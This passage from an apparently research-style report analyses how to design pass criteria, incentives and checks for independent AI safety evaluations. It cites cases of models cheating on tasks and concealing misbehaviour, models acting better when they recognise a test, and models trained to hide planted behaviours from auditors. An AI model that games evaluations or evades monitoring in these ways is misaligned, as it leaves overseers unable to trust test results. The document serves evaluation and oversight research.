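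Radiologists in these studies had no financial reason to stop searching, but an evaluator whose reward depends on the verdict does, and might stop early even if satisfaction of search is not a real effect. Radiologists also finish an image within minutes, whereas an AI evaluator who finds a failure on the second day may spend the remaining time documenting it.

### Goals as stopping points

People may also stop at a target number even when nothing depends on reaching it. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as Reference Points*, argued that people treat falling short of a goal as a loss and going beyond it as a gain. Since losses feel larger than gains of the same size, a person should try hardest just before reaching the goal and ease off just after. They tested this by asking respondents about imaginary people who had performed equally well but set themselves different goals. Respondents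 tended to expect more effort from the person just short of their goal. These answers show how people think goals affect effort, which may differ from how people behave.

In *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2017) examined almost ten million marathon finishing times and found that they bunch just below round numbers such as four hours. Some of the bunching comes from runners who plan for a round number, and some from runners who speed up near the end when they are close to one. Prizes, qualifying times and pacesetters do not explain the bunching. Nobody assigned the goals at random, but the pattern is hard to explain if runners care only about their time.

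A pass criterion could work like one of these round numbers. If a developer announces that two failures mean a fail, evaluators who have found one may push harder to find the second and then relax, even if they receive a flat fee. A contract that specifies ten days of testing could have the same effect. This might help a developer that wants a minimum amount of work and hurt one that wants to hear about every failure.

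However, runners can see the clock and always know how far they have to go, whereas an evaluator doesn't know whether a second failure exists. An ambitious goal might keep a runner going for the last two kilometres, but an evaluator who has found nothing for a week may conclude that the goal can't be reached. How strongly goals affect a search therefore also depends on whether anyone tells the evaluator which findings count.

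### Paying people to find new failures

Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, come closest to an experiment on the pay of AI evaluators. They asked whether people find a wider range of failures when they earn more for failures unlike those already found. The September 2025 draft reports two experiments, both registered in advance, with 521 and 554 participants recruited online in the United States. (Elsewhere the draft gives the number as "over 200".)

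Participants held three conversations with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, and tried to make it write harassing messages. Software from OpenAI scored each reply for harassment from 0 to 1, and participants saw the score immediately. The control group earned a bonus in proportion to this score. The treatment group's bonus also depended on a novelty score, which measured how much a reply differed in meaning from everything the model had written earlier in the experiment.

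The two experiments differed in how novelty affected pay. In the first, the bonus was multiplied by a novelty score from 0 to 1, so the treatment group could earn at most what the control group earned for an equally harassing reply. In the second, the score ranged from 1 to 2, so the treatment group earned at least as much. Rehse and colleagues used both ranges to separate the effect of rewarding novelty from the effect of paying people less or more.

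Their main outcome was harassment multiplied by novelty. They expected the treatment group to do better on it, but in both experiments it did worse. The treatment group's replies were less harassing, and the best reply from each conversation was slightly more novel, by an amount that could easily be chance. One-sided tests in favour of the control group, the opposite direction from the prediction, gave p-values of 0.025 and 0.037. Doubling them, as is usual when either direction would have been of interest, gives 0.05 and about 0.07. The harm from rewarding novelty is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

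The treatment group, which was offered the novelty bonus, wrote more varied messages than the control group and covered different subjects, but the model's replies were not consistently more varied. When Rehse and colleagues counted only replies above a minimum level of harassment, the replies to the treatment group were more novel at every minimum they tried. That comparison needs some caution because the bonus also affected which replies were counted.

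The draft also reports efficiency, the amount of novel harassment elicited per euro of bonus. The treatment group was more efficient in the first experiment and less efficient in the second. But the payment formulas would produce this pattern even if both groups behaved identically. Suppose a member of each group gets a reply that scores 0.8 for harassment and 0.5 for novelty, and the full bonus is €1.

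| Experiment and group | Bonus paid | Harassment × novelty | Amount bought per euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, control | €0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| First, treatment | €0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Second, control | €0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Second, treatment | €1.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Measuring novelty on a scale from 1 to 2 in the second experiment changes the numbers but not their order. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that the design explains part of the first result. With these formulas, though, efficiency is weak evidence of whether the bonus changed anyone's behaviour in either experiment.

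In sessions that typically lasted a little over half an hour, the groups did not differ significantly in how many messages they sent or how much text they wrote. This was true even in the second experiment, where the treatment group could earn up to twice as much for the same harassment. Everyone had three conversations, which limited how much they could increase their effort. No group worked for a flat fee, so the experiments can't show whether having a bonus at all made people try harder.

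Only the treatment group saw a novelty score, so the groups differed in feedback as well as pay, and either difference could have distracted people from getting harassing replies. Rehse and colleagues think that pursuing two aims at once made a hard task harder, and suggest having people explore new subjects first and then look for harassment within them. They also note that people can learn from a single score how unusual their last reply was, but not which areas nobody has explored.

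These participants were members of the public using an old and weak model, and they immediately saw a score for how well each attempt had worked. Professional evaluators are more skilled and often must judge for themselves whether they have found anything. The result is still a reason to be careful with contracts that pay only for new kinds of failure, since skilled evaluators also have to divide their attention between finding something unusual and making an attack work.

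For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had 25 people carry out 104 audits and told them the correct answer after each one. Because everyone received this feedback, the study does not show how it affected their effort.

### A trial that varies the pass criterion

None of these experiments changes an announced pass criterion and measures how people search for failures in an AI system. A trial could do this with several copies of one model, half with two planted failures and half with none. Each evaluator would get one copy, the same flat fee and up to two working days. Anyone could stop early and spend the remaining time on other paid work, so continuing would mean giving up that pay.

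To give evaluators a stake in the verdict, the organisers could give money to a charity of the evaluator's choice whenever a flawed copy failed. They would then assign evaluators at random to one of four criteria:

- a panel decides after the search whether the findings are serious enough for a fail verdict;
- the organisers announce beforehand that one confirmed failure is enough;
- they announce beforehand that two are necessary;
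- they seal the criterion until the end and say only that one and two are equally likely.

Half of the evaluators in each group would learn immediately whether a finding counted, and the other half would learn only at the end. The organisers could then separate the effect of the criterion from the effect of feedback, which was not possible in the experiments on novelty pay.

The main outcome would be the share of planted failures that evaluators found and reported. Hours would be a secondary measure, because people can search for longer without finding more. The logs would help explain the misses. If the planted failure never appeared in the system's answers, the evaluator stopped too soon or looked in the wrong place. If it appeared and the evaluator didn't report it, the evaluator overlooked it or judged it too minor. False reports on copies without planted failures would show whether a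 group found more only by reporting everything. The organisers would have to check those reports, since a copy with no planted failure may still have a real one.

The trial should use two sizes of donation, because in the two-round example the effect of commitment depended on the evaluator's stake. With only one size, the organisers could mistake a result specific to that size for a general rule.

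The number of evaluators needed depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. In the earlier example, doubt about whether the developer would act on a finding reduced the chance of finding a flaw from 75% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a comparison of two criteria needs about 55 searches of flawed copies under each criterion. For a difference between 60% and 50%, it needs about 385 searches under each. Including the copies without failures doubles both numbers.

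Only a few hundred people work full time at organisations that specialise in AI safety evaluation, so the larger version would have to include others, perhaps penetration testers or machine-learning students. Each participant could instead search several copies, but the results would no longer be independent, and participants who learned the truth about one copy would approach the next differently.

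Planted failures may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. The organisers could run a pilot to choose failures that a determined evaluator finds about half the time. If almost everyone or almost nobody found them, the criterion would appear to make no difference even if it changed how hard evaluators searched.

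## Can a pass criterion be fixed in advance and believed?

The organisers of a trial with planted failures can write a short pass criterion because they know what evaluators might find. A developer has to write a criterion for failures nobody has seen yet. If the criterion leaves a question open, the developer can settle it later, when it knows which answer would let it release the system. An evaluator that expects this has much less reason to trust the criterion or to search harder because of it.

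### What the criterion has to settle

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the harm categories, the failure rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before any decision about deployment. A criterion meant to bind a developer needs a little more than this, and the table gives an invented example for cyberattacks.

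| Point to settle | Wording that leaves it open | Wording that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | "Meaningful help with an attack" | A working attack on any machine in an agreed test network |
| Severity | "Serious" findings block release | A finding blocks release if the attacker gains full control of the machine |
| Number | "A pattern of failures" | Two failures that use different methods |
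| Conditions of access | "The release model" | A named version, with safeguards switched off, for 20 business days |
| Odd cases | (nothing) | Separate scoring rules for cheating, refusals and crashed runs |
| Minimum search | "Thorough testing" | 3,000 sampled answers and 15 days of open-ended search |
| What follows from a fail | "We will take the findings into account" | No release until the developer has made repairs and the system has passed a full retest |

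The sample size of 3,000 comes from the rate of dangerous answers that the test should detect. If a system gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample of 300 has a 26% chance, so a developer that promised only "sampling" could test 300 answers, keep its promise, and probably find no dangerous answers.

Conditions of access matter because the same model can behave very differently in different set-ups. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had both the final model and what it calls a "railfree" version, apparently one with some safeguards removed. If a criterion doesn't specify which version counts, the developer can choose between two sets of results. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) ties a safety claim to a frozen configuration of model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits,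 and the claim lapses if any of these changes.

The way an evaluator counts refusals can change the verdict. Suppose a system is given 100 dangerous tasks, completes 40, gets 40 wrong and refuses 20. Its score is 40% if refusals count as incomplete tasks and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. If the limit is 45%, the system passes under the first method and fails under the second. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), a template for researchers, requires them to state beforehand how they will handle refused, filtered or malformed responses, because it is easy to pick the convenient treatment afterwards.

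A pass criterion also needs to specify the number of attempts. A system that completes a dangerous task 30% of the time scores 30% on average, but it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. For many dangerous tasks, the chance of at least one success is more relevant because an attacker can usually try again. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the same AI agent frequently produces different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions, and recommends running every task several times.

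### How a scoring rule can decide the verdict

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating was treated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within its rules.

Suppose OpenAI had promised (it did not) to hold back any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 would have passed under one scoring rule and not under the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos, so the outcome of a promise to hold back any model that beat all earlier ones would also have depended on how cheating was scored.

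The criterion also has to specify whether the limit applies to the best estimate or to the upper end of its confidence interval. The model's best estimate is 11.3 hours and the upper end is 40 hours, so with a limit of 30 hours it would pass on the best estimate but fail on the upper end.

Before the evaluation began, METR had a rule that cheating would be scored as failure. A pass criterion that specified this rule would have given a clear pass, but based on a number that METR itself did not consider robust. The rule assumes that a model that cheated could not have solved the task honestly, while counting cheating as success assumes that it could. Neither assumption is safe, and cheating had spoiled the results on some of the most informative long tasks.

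A criterion therefore needs a third possible result, "inconclusive", and a rule for what happens next. A test could count as inconclusive if the evaluator detects cheating in more than, say, 5% of attempts. If the developer may release the system after an inconclusive test, a model that cheats a great deal is easier to release than one that doesn't. Requiring a better test before release would give the developer a reason to help build one. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the criterion would need to fix those as well.

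### Searching freely under a fixed standard

A standard can stay fixed while evaluators change their search from day to day, so even a long list of fixed points can leave them the discretion they need to look for unknown failures.

With a test suite, the evaluator can experiment on tasks that don't count toward the result. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, suggests dividing the tasks into three sets. The evaluator tries things out by hand on two to five tasks, uses 70–80% to improve its prompts and settings, and keeps the remaining 20–30% unseen until it has finished adjusting. The reported result comes only from the last set. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* adds that researchers should disclose how many versions they tried. Someone who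 tested fifteen prompts may have done nothing wrong, but may also have picked the one that gave the expected answer.

Open-ended search is harder to reconcile with a fixed standard, because the evaluator chooses each test based on the results of the last and decides when to stop. With an ordinary significance test, an evaluator that recalculates after every case and stops as soon as the result looks significant will eventually find apparent evidence against a system that meets the standard. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use a kind of test that remains valid whenever the search stops.

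Their standard applies to groups of inputs, such as chemistry questions or notes about a patient's housing. It requires the system to perform acceptably in every group that makes up at least a certain share of its use (5% in their experiments). The evaluator can choose any group it suspects, draw a random case from it and, in effect, bet against the system.

Suppose the standard is 80% correct answers and the evaluator starts with a stake of $1. It suspects a group in which it thinks only half of the answers are correct. A wrong answer then multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and a right one multiplies it by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. If the system is right exactly 80% of the time, the average multiplier is

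0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1

so the bet is fair. If the system does better than that, the evaluator loses money on average.

The system fails when the stake reaches $20. If it really meets the standard in every group, its chance of ever failing is at most one in twenty. If the chance were higher, evaluators who each started with $1 and stopped on reaching $20 would hold more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a game that doesn't favour them. This limit holds however the evaluator picks its groups and whenever it stops, provided it places each bet before seeing the answer. If the system is as weak as the evaluator suspects, the stake grows quickly. Seven wrong answers and six right ones, in any order, turn $1 into about $36.

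A pass takes longer to establish, because an evaluator that has found nothing so far might still find something with its next idea. Zhou and colleagues have the organisers set a budget of cases in advance. They prove that until the evaluator has used up this budget, no valid test of this kind can detect a justified pass more often than its permitted error rate, here 5%. Once the budget runs out, a second bet begins, this time in the system's favour. If the evaluator bets that 95% of answers are correct, each right answer multiplies the stake by about 1.19, so it takes 18 right answers in a row to reach $20. With a budget of 50 cases, the second bet starts on case 50, so the earliest possible pass comes on case 67.

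This gives the developer a minimum search that it can check by counting, but the developer still can't tell how much thought went into choosing the cases. In simulations with science questions, Zhou and colleagues secretly made a system worse at chemistry. Auditors that followed a sampling plan fixed beforehand often passed the damaged system. These passes were mathematically correct, because a pass meant only that the system had survived that particular audit. An auditor that knew exactly where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove it.

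Zhou and colleagues also tested a real system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the 83% standard, but its accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The most successful auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. All the auditors in these experiments were programs, so nobody yet knows how people would search under such a rule.

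The method suits failures that are fairly common within some recognisable group. It is less useful when the worry is a single clever prompt that gets the system to explain how to make a weapon, because red-teamers write such prompts deliberately rather than drawing them at random. One prompt confirmed to work is then enough to fail the system without any statistics, but a report that found none is still as hard to interpret as before.

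### Testing again after a fail

Most criteria will let a developer repair a system and try again. Unless the rules account for repeated attempts, a bad system can pass simply because it is tested enough times.

Suppose the criterion requires that fewer than 5% of answers be dangerous, and the system passes if a random sample of 59 answers contains no dangerous ones. A system with a rate of exactly 5% has just under a 5% chance of passing. If the developer submits that system ten times and the repairs between attempts don't change the rate, the chance that it passes at least once is about 39%. deVadoss says the usual practice is to rerun the same test at each attempt, and points out that this gives no guarantee over a series of attempts.

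One remedy is to halve the permitted chance of a wrong pass with each retest, starting at 2.5%. The total chance of a wrong pass then stays below 5% however often the developer returns. The first test needs 72 clean answers and the fifth needs 126. This also makes good systems less likely to pass. A system that gives a dangerous answer only 1% of the time would pass the first test 48% of the time and the fifth only 28%.

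deVadoss also considers a scheme in which each pass earns back some of the allowance for error. This keeps the later tests within reach but gives a weaker guarantee. It limits, roughly speaking, the share of passes that are wrong, and doesn't limit the chance of ever issuing a wrong one. All of deVadoss's numerical evidence is simulated. A developer that wants its criterion believed would at least have to say how many retests it allows and report all of them.

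### Who holds the developer to its word

The simplest commitment is a public promise, and a developer that breaks it damages its reputation. But the developer can usually rewrite the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

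The argument for such an exception is serious. If a careful developer stops while its rivals carry on, less careful companies may produce equally dangerous systems. For an evaluator, though, the exception removes the promise when competition is close, which is probably also when a developer is most tempted to explain a failure away. The evaluator can't know at the start how close the competition will be at the end. A developer that wants to stay free to change its policy could still promise not to change the criterion for any evaluation already under way, which would restrict it much less than a permanent pledge.

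A public promise also works only if people find out when the developer breaks it. METR says readers should not treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the right to block some of METR's conclusions. A developer could keep its secrets and still let the evaluator publish the criterion and the verdict without approval.

*Timestamped sealed records* address the narrower problem of proving that nobody altered the criterion. The developer runs the document through a standard function that turns any text into a short string of characters, and publishes the string with a date. When the developer later reveals the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the strings. Even a tiny change to the text would produce a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. But an evaluator who suspects that the document says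 either "one failure" or "two failures" could run both versions and see which one matches, so the developer has to add a long random number to the text first.

A sealed record would let the evaluator in the earlier two-round example check whether the developer had changed the sealed criterion. It wouldn't stop a developer from sealing two criteria and revealing the more convenient one, so the evaluator needs to receive a single string before starting work. It also wouldn't make the developer act on a fail.

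Escrow, in which a third party holds something for both sides, achieves about as much as a published string if the third party only keeps the document. It achieves more if the third party also decides whether a finding meets the criterion, and more still if the third party holds money that the developer forfeits for ignoring a fail. If releasing after a fail would save the developer $50 million, and the third party would establish the breach half of the time, the deposit would have to exceed $100 million to deter the developer. Few evaluation contracts are likely to involve sums like that, so escrow may be more useful for settling disputes than for punishing a determined company.

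All of these arrangements raise the question of who judges the findings. A developer that controls the judging can corrupt even a perfectly sealed test, and deVadoss admits to having no answer to this. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and respond to draft findings at set points, with their responses on record. Unresolved disagreements would go to arbitration or a similar procedure.

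A law can impose penalties that a private contract can't. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But they can change the framework as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so under this law a developer in Anthropic's position could still drop a pledge if it explained why.

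A regulator could also work through companies the developer depends on. deVadoss suggests enforcing conformance where systems are distributed, where they earn money and where someone else takes on the risk. For example, an insurer could refuse to pay for harm from a system released after it failed its evaluation. Brundage and colleagues expect pressure from customers, investors and insurers to fill some of the gap until formal rules exist.

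### What standards bodies and experts ask for

Official guidance has so far concentrated on measurement. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's voluntary practices cover defining objectives, running benchmarks and reporting results. According to the Princeton comment, they include setting clear objectives before choosing a benchmark and qualifying the claims made from the results.

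The international network is more explicit about timing and tells evaluators to define precisely, in advance, what they are measuring. In its glossary, it calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluation and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before work with the model begins. Drafting the report first is a good test of a criterion, because gaps become obvious when someone has to write the sentence announcing a fail.

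But the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover red-teaming or the interpretation of results. A pass criterion is a rule for interpreting results, so an evaluator could follow the guidance fully while the developer remained free to decide what the score meant. The guidance also notes that the EU's code of practice requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements concern whether the test is sound, so a developer could meet all three without saying what score would stop a release.

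Brundage and colleagues come closer to asking for a rule for reaching a verdict. They want every audit to apply predefined criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence of safety, and they recommend registering the questions, metrics and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. They acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough yet. But they also want auditors to be free to choose their methods, define what counts as success or failure, and change the scope as problems emerge. Otherwise a company could technically keep its commitments while the audit missed the real risks.

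These demands conflict if "predefined" means that the developer writes everything down at the start and the evaluator follows it. They are easier to combine if the evaluator helps write the criterion and both sides fix the rules for the verdict but leave the method open. The evaluator could then add a new area, such as deception, in a dated addition written before testing it. An addition written after a surprising discovery is harder to defend because the evaluator already knows the result. Under the contract, such discoveries could go to an independent panel, so that they are neither left out nor presented as foreseen.

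The evidence that preregistration helps comes from other sciences. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues for bringing it into AI research and says it lets reviewers tell predictions from explanations invented afterwards. The paper also cites survey research in which scientists reported more stress and longer projects but still recommended the practice. An evaluator with two weeks of access can't spend one of them negotiating a plan, so the developer and the evaluator would need to agree on the criterion before access begins.

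### When the fixed test is wrong

A developer that commits to a pass criterion in advance is bound by the test's errors as well as its standard. Researchers at Princeton University found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a benchmark that tests AI agents on customer service tasks. The errors made agents look overconfident on tasks they had solved. When the researchers kept only the tasks they had verified, agents' scores for predicting their own success improved in almost every case. A pass criterion based on the original key would have penalised agents for correct answers.

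A developer that can freely correct errors in the test will look hardest for the ones that count against it. But if nobody can correct them, a misprint may force the developer to delay a safe system, and it will probably refuse to sign such a criterion again. An independent reviewer could instead correct the test without seeing the system's answers, and so without knowing whether a correction helps or hurts the system's score. The evaluator then rescores everything with the corrected key and publishes both the original and corrected results.

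This works for answer keys and broken software, but less well when the standard itself turns out to be badly chosen, for instance because a "dangerous" task is in standard textbooks. Allowing only changes that make the criterion stricter would protect the evaluator, but it would not fix this problem. The developer may have to accept some unnecessary delays in order to be believed, and it can reduce them by first trying the criterion on an older system.

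### Training to the criterion

Once a criterion is published, the developer's staff know what to aim at. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, by which people who have to meet a target work on the number and neglect what it was supposed to measure. A developer might train its system to refuse the exact kinds of request in the criterion but not similar ones.

A developer can publish a pass rule, such as that two successful attacks mean a fail, without knowing which attacks the evaluator will try. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to view, keep or train on evaluators' test material without permission. They also suggest that evaluators add canary data, distinctive text that would later reveal whether a model had trained on the material. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes that independent bodies keep unseen test sets under controlled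 access. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a similar NIST program, though not for safety testing, announced in July 2026. It scores models on data their developers can't see, beginning with models that process images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Secret test questions don't help if the system can tell that someone is testing it. In deVadoss's formula, a system that fails at rate p in normal use, recognises a test with probability d, and then cuts its failure rate by a fraction ε will fail in tests at rate p(1 − dε). For example, a system that normally gives dangerous answers 10% of the time, recognises eight tests in ten, and then avoids 90% of its failures would fail only 2.8% of the time in tests. Its chance of producing 59 clean answers in a row would rise from 0.2% to 19%.

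deVadoss's remedy is to test on real use. Before the system goes into service, the auditor secretly selects a random set of future interactions and publishes a sealed record of the selection. It judges those interactions afterwards and then reveals which ones they were. The system can't behave better during the test because nothing distinguishes the selected interactions from the rest. By then, however, the system is already in service, so a criterion of this kind can only stop a wider release or force a withdrawal. It also requires someone to read real users' conversations.

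If a developer trains a model to meet the criterion, a fail can be more reassuring than a pass. METR treated GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating, and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, as a sign that OpenAI could catch worse problems, partly because OpenAI had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable. METR would be more worried by a later model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to hide them. Under a criterion that counted instances of misbehaviour, the later model would pass and the earlier one would fail. To avoid that, the developer would also have to commit to what it will not do in training. METR says that confirming a model has not just become better at evading monitoring takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

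## How can hidden effort be made visible?

Even when both sides trust a pass criterion, the developer can't tell from it how well the evaluator searched. The developer needs evidence about the search itself. It can plant known failures in the system for the evaluator to find, compare the findings of two evaluators, pay for a second opinion or read the evaluator's records. An evaluator that knows how a check works may be able to satisfy it without searching well, so the developer also has to consider how an evaluator could most easily appear diligent.

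### Planted failures

Suppose the developer gives the evaluator a copy of the system with five planted failures. In a full search, the evaluator finds each one with probability 0.8, and in a cursory search with probability 0.3. The chance that a full search finds at least four is

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.737

The same sum for a cursory search gives 0.031. If the developer pays a bonus for finding at least four, searching fully raises the chance of earning it by 0.706. The bonus must therefore be at least 1/0.706, or about 1.42, times the extra cost of a full search.

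| Plants needed for the bonus | Chance under full search | Chance under cursory search | Smallest bonus (extra cost = 1) | Average payment (extra cost = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.737 | 0.031 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.328 | 0.002 | 3.07 | 1.01 |

With four plants required, the developer pays about 4% more than the extra work costs, compared with about 75% more under the $50,000 bounty in the 13.9-day example. Plants also reward effort on a safe system, where a bounty for real failures pays nothing. But an evaluator that searches fully still loses the bonus about a quarter of the time.

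These figures overstate how well planted failures work, because they assume the evaluator can choose between only two levels of effort. Suppose the evaluator could also run a partial search, at half the extra cost of a full one, that finds each plant with probability 0.7. The partial search would find at least four plants 53% of the time, so the evaluator would choose it over the full search. To make the evaluator prefer the full search again, the developer would have to raise the bonus to 2.39 times the full search's extra cost.

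Companies that pay people to label AI training data use a similar check. They mix in "golden questions", whose answers they already know, and can pay a bonus to workers who get enough of them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when workers adjust their effort to the test. For example, with 50 golden questions and a pass mark of 70%, a worker who answers 80% of questions correctly passes 97% of the time, and one who answers 75% correctly passes 84% of the time. With 500 golden questions, both pass more than 99% of the time, so the better worker can put in less effort with almost no risk of failing.

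The company then has to move the pass mark closer to the standard it wants, and workers who meet that standard will fail more often through bad luck. If effort were fixed, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially as the number of checks, n, grew. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) when workers dislike risk and adjust their effort to the test. By that formula, going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.3.

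Liu and colleagues conclude from the model that golden questions should have answers that are certain and should look like the other questions. In an experiment with 90 people who compared chatbot answers, some golden questions were ordinary items with a clear best answer, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary-looking ones better separated people who were accurate on the rest of the task from people who weren't. This shows that they are better at detecting careful work, but it doesn't show that they make people work more carefully. Liu and colleagues recommend using from a few tens to a hundred golden questions, and it is far easier to find that many among chatbot answers than among failures in an AI system.

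The two rules also conflict. If everyone would recognise a planted failure, the correct answer is certain, but finding the failure shows only that the evaluator looked, not whether they would have recognised a doubtful case.

### Making plants resemble real failures

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a copy of a model on examples of it or on invented documents that describe it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *AuditBench* to plant 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged across the tools the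 agent could use.

An evaluator that found individual planted failures at those rates would find at least four out of five about 20% of the time with the easy type and 1% of the time with the hard type. Its bonus would depend heavily on how the developer had planted the failures, which doesn't measure the evaluator's effort.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for the possibility that some planted behaviors are easier to find because the model shows them more often. They trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, tools that read a model's internal activity detected the quirk much more easily under some training methods than others. Blending the quirk into the model's ordinary training, which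 is closer to how real faults arise, often made it harder to detect. Planting behaviors the quicker way, without this blending, may therefore make an evaluator look better than it is.

Planting a failure quickly also leaves clues. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) could identify what a model had learned from finetuning by comparing its internal activity before and after, even on unrelated text. They advise mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. A developer that plants failures should also avoid giving the evaluator the unaltered model for comparison.

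An evaluator can detect some planted facts without special access to the model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that asking a model whether it had any "surprising beliefs" was an effective way to expose a planted fact, because of quirks in the invented training documents. An evaluator that knew this trick could earn its bonus in an afternoon without looking for a real failure.

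Skill at finding planted behaviours may not carry over to real failures, even when nobody is cheating. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that had helped investigators find planted behaviours in earlier studies. They measured whether the tools helped an AI agent predict if a change to the prompt would alter a behaviour that had arisen naturally. In one example, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. Predicting the effect of an edit differs from finding a hidden behaviour, so the result is a reason for caution about tests that use planted behaviours, but it doesn't prove that they fail.

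A developer could avoid much of this by using real failures. If its own staff have already found ten, it could give the evaluator a list of seven and keep three back as checks. Nobody has to train anything into the model, and the three are as natural as any failure the evaluator might find. But because staff have already found them, they are probably easier to find than the failures that remain.

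Even if the planted failures are realistic, the evaluator might stop once it has found enough of them for the bonus, so the developer should keep their number secret. A handful of planted failures also gives only a rough measure of how thorough the search was. If the evaluator finds four out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of finding a failure runs from 28% to over 99%. If a system had a 50% chance of containing a failure before the evaluation, the chance that it contains one despite a clean report could be anywhere from below 1% to 42%.

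### Comparing two evaluators

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate how many failures two evaluators have missed. Suppose one evaluator finds 12 failures, another independently finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second evaluator found half of the first one's failures, which suggests that it finds about half of all failures. Its 10 failures would then be half of the total:

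12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the evaluators found 16 different failures out of an estimated 20, so about 4 remain unfound. The overlap between their findings can also be used to estimate how well each evaluator searched. The first found about 60% of all the failures and the second about 50%. The developer doesn't have to plant any failures to get these estimates.

Luck alone can move the estimate considerably. If there are 20 failures and the evaluators find 12 and 10 of them at random, the overlap is 6, which gives the correct estimate of 20, only 35% of the time. Nearly half the time it is 5 or 7, which gives an estimate of 24 or 17.

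A more serious problem is that some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose the system has 10 easy failures and 30 hard ones. On average, the first evaluator finds 8 easy and 4 hard failures, and the second finds 7 easy and 3 hard. If they work independently, they share an average of 5.6 easy failures and 0.4 hard ones. The evaluators again find 12 and 10 failures, with 6 in common, so the estimate is again 20. But this system has 40 failures, and 24 of them remain undiscovered.

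Both evaluators tend to find the same easy failures, which makes the search look more complete than it is. This can happen even if they use identical prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives each prompt its own probability of producing a failure, p, so the chance of seeing no failures in N tries is (1 − p)^N. If a prompt fails 20% of the time, ten tries have an 89% chance of producing at least one failure. If it fails 1% of the time, that chance is only 10%, and both evaluators are likely to record the prompt as safe.

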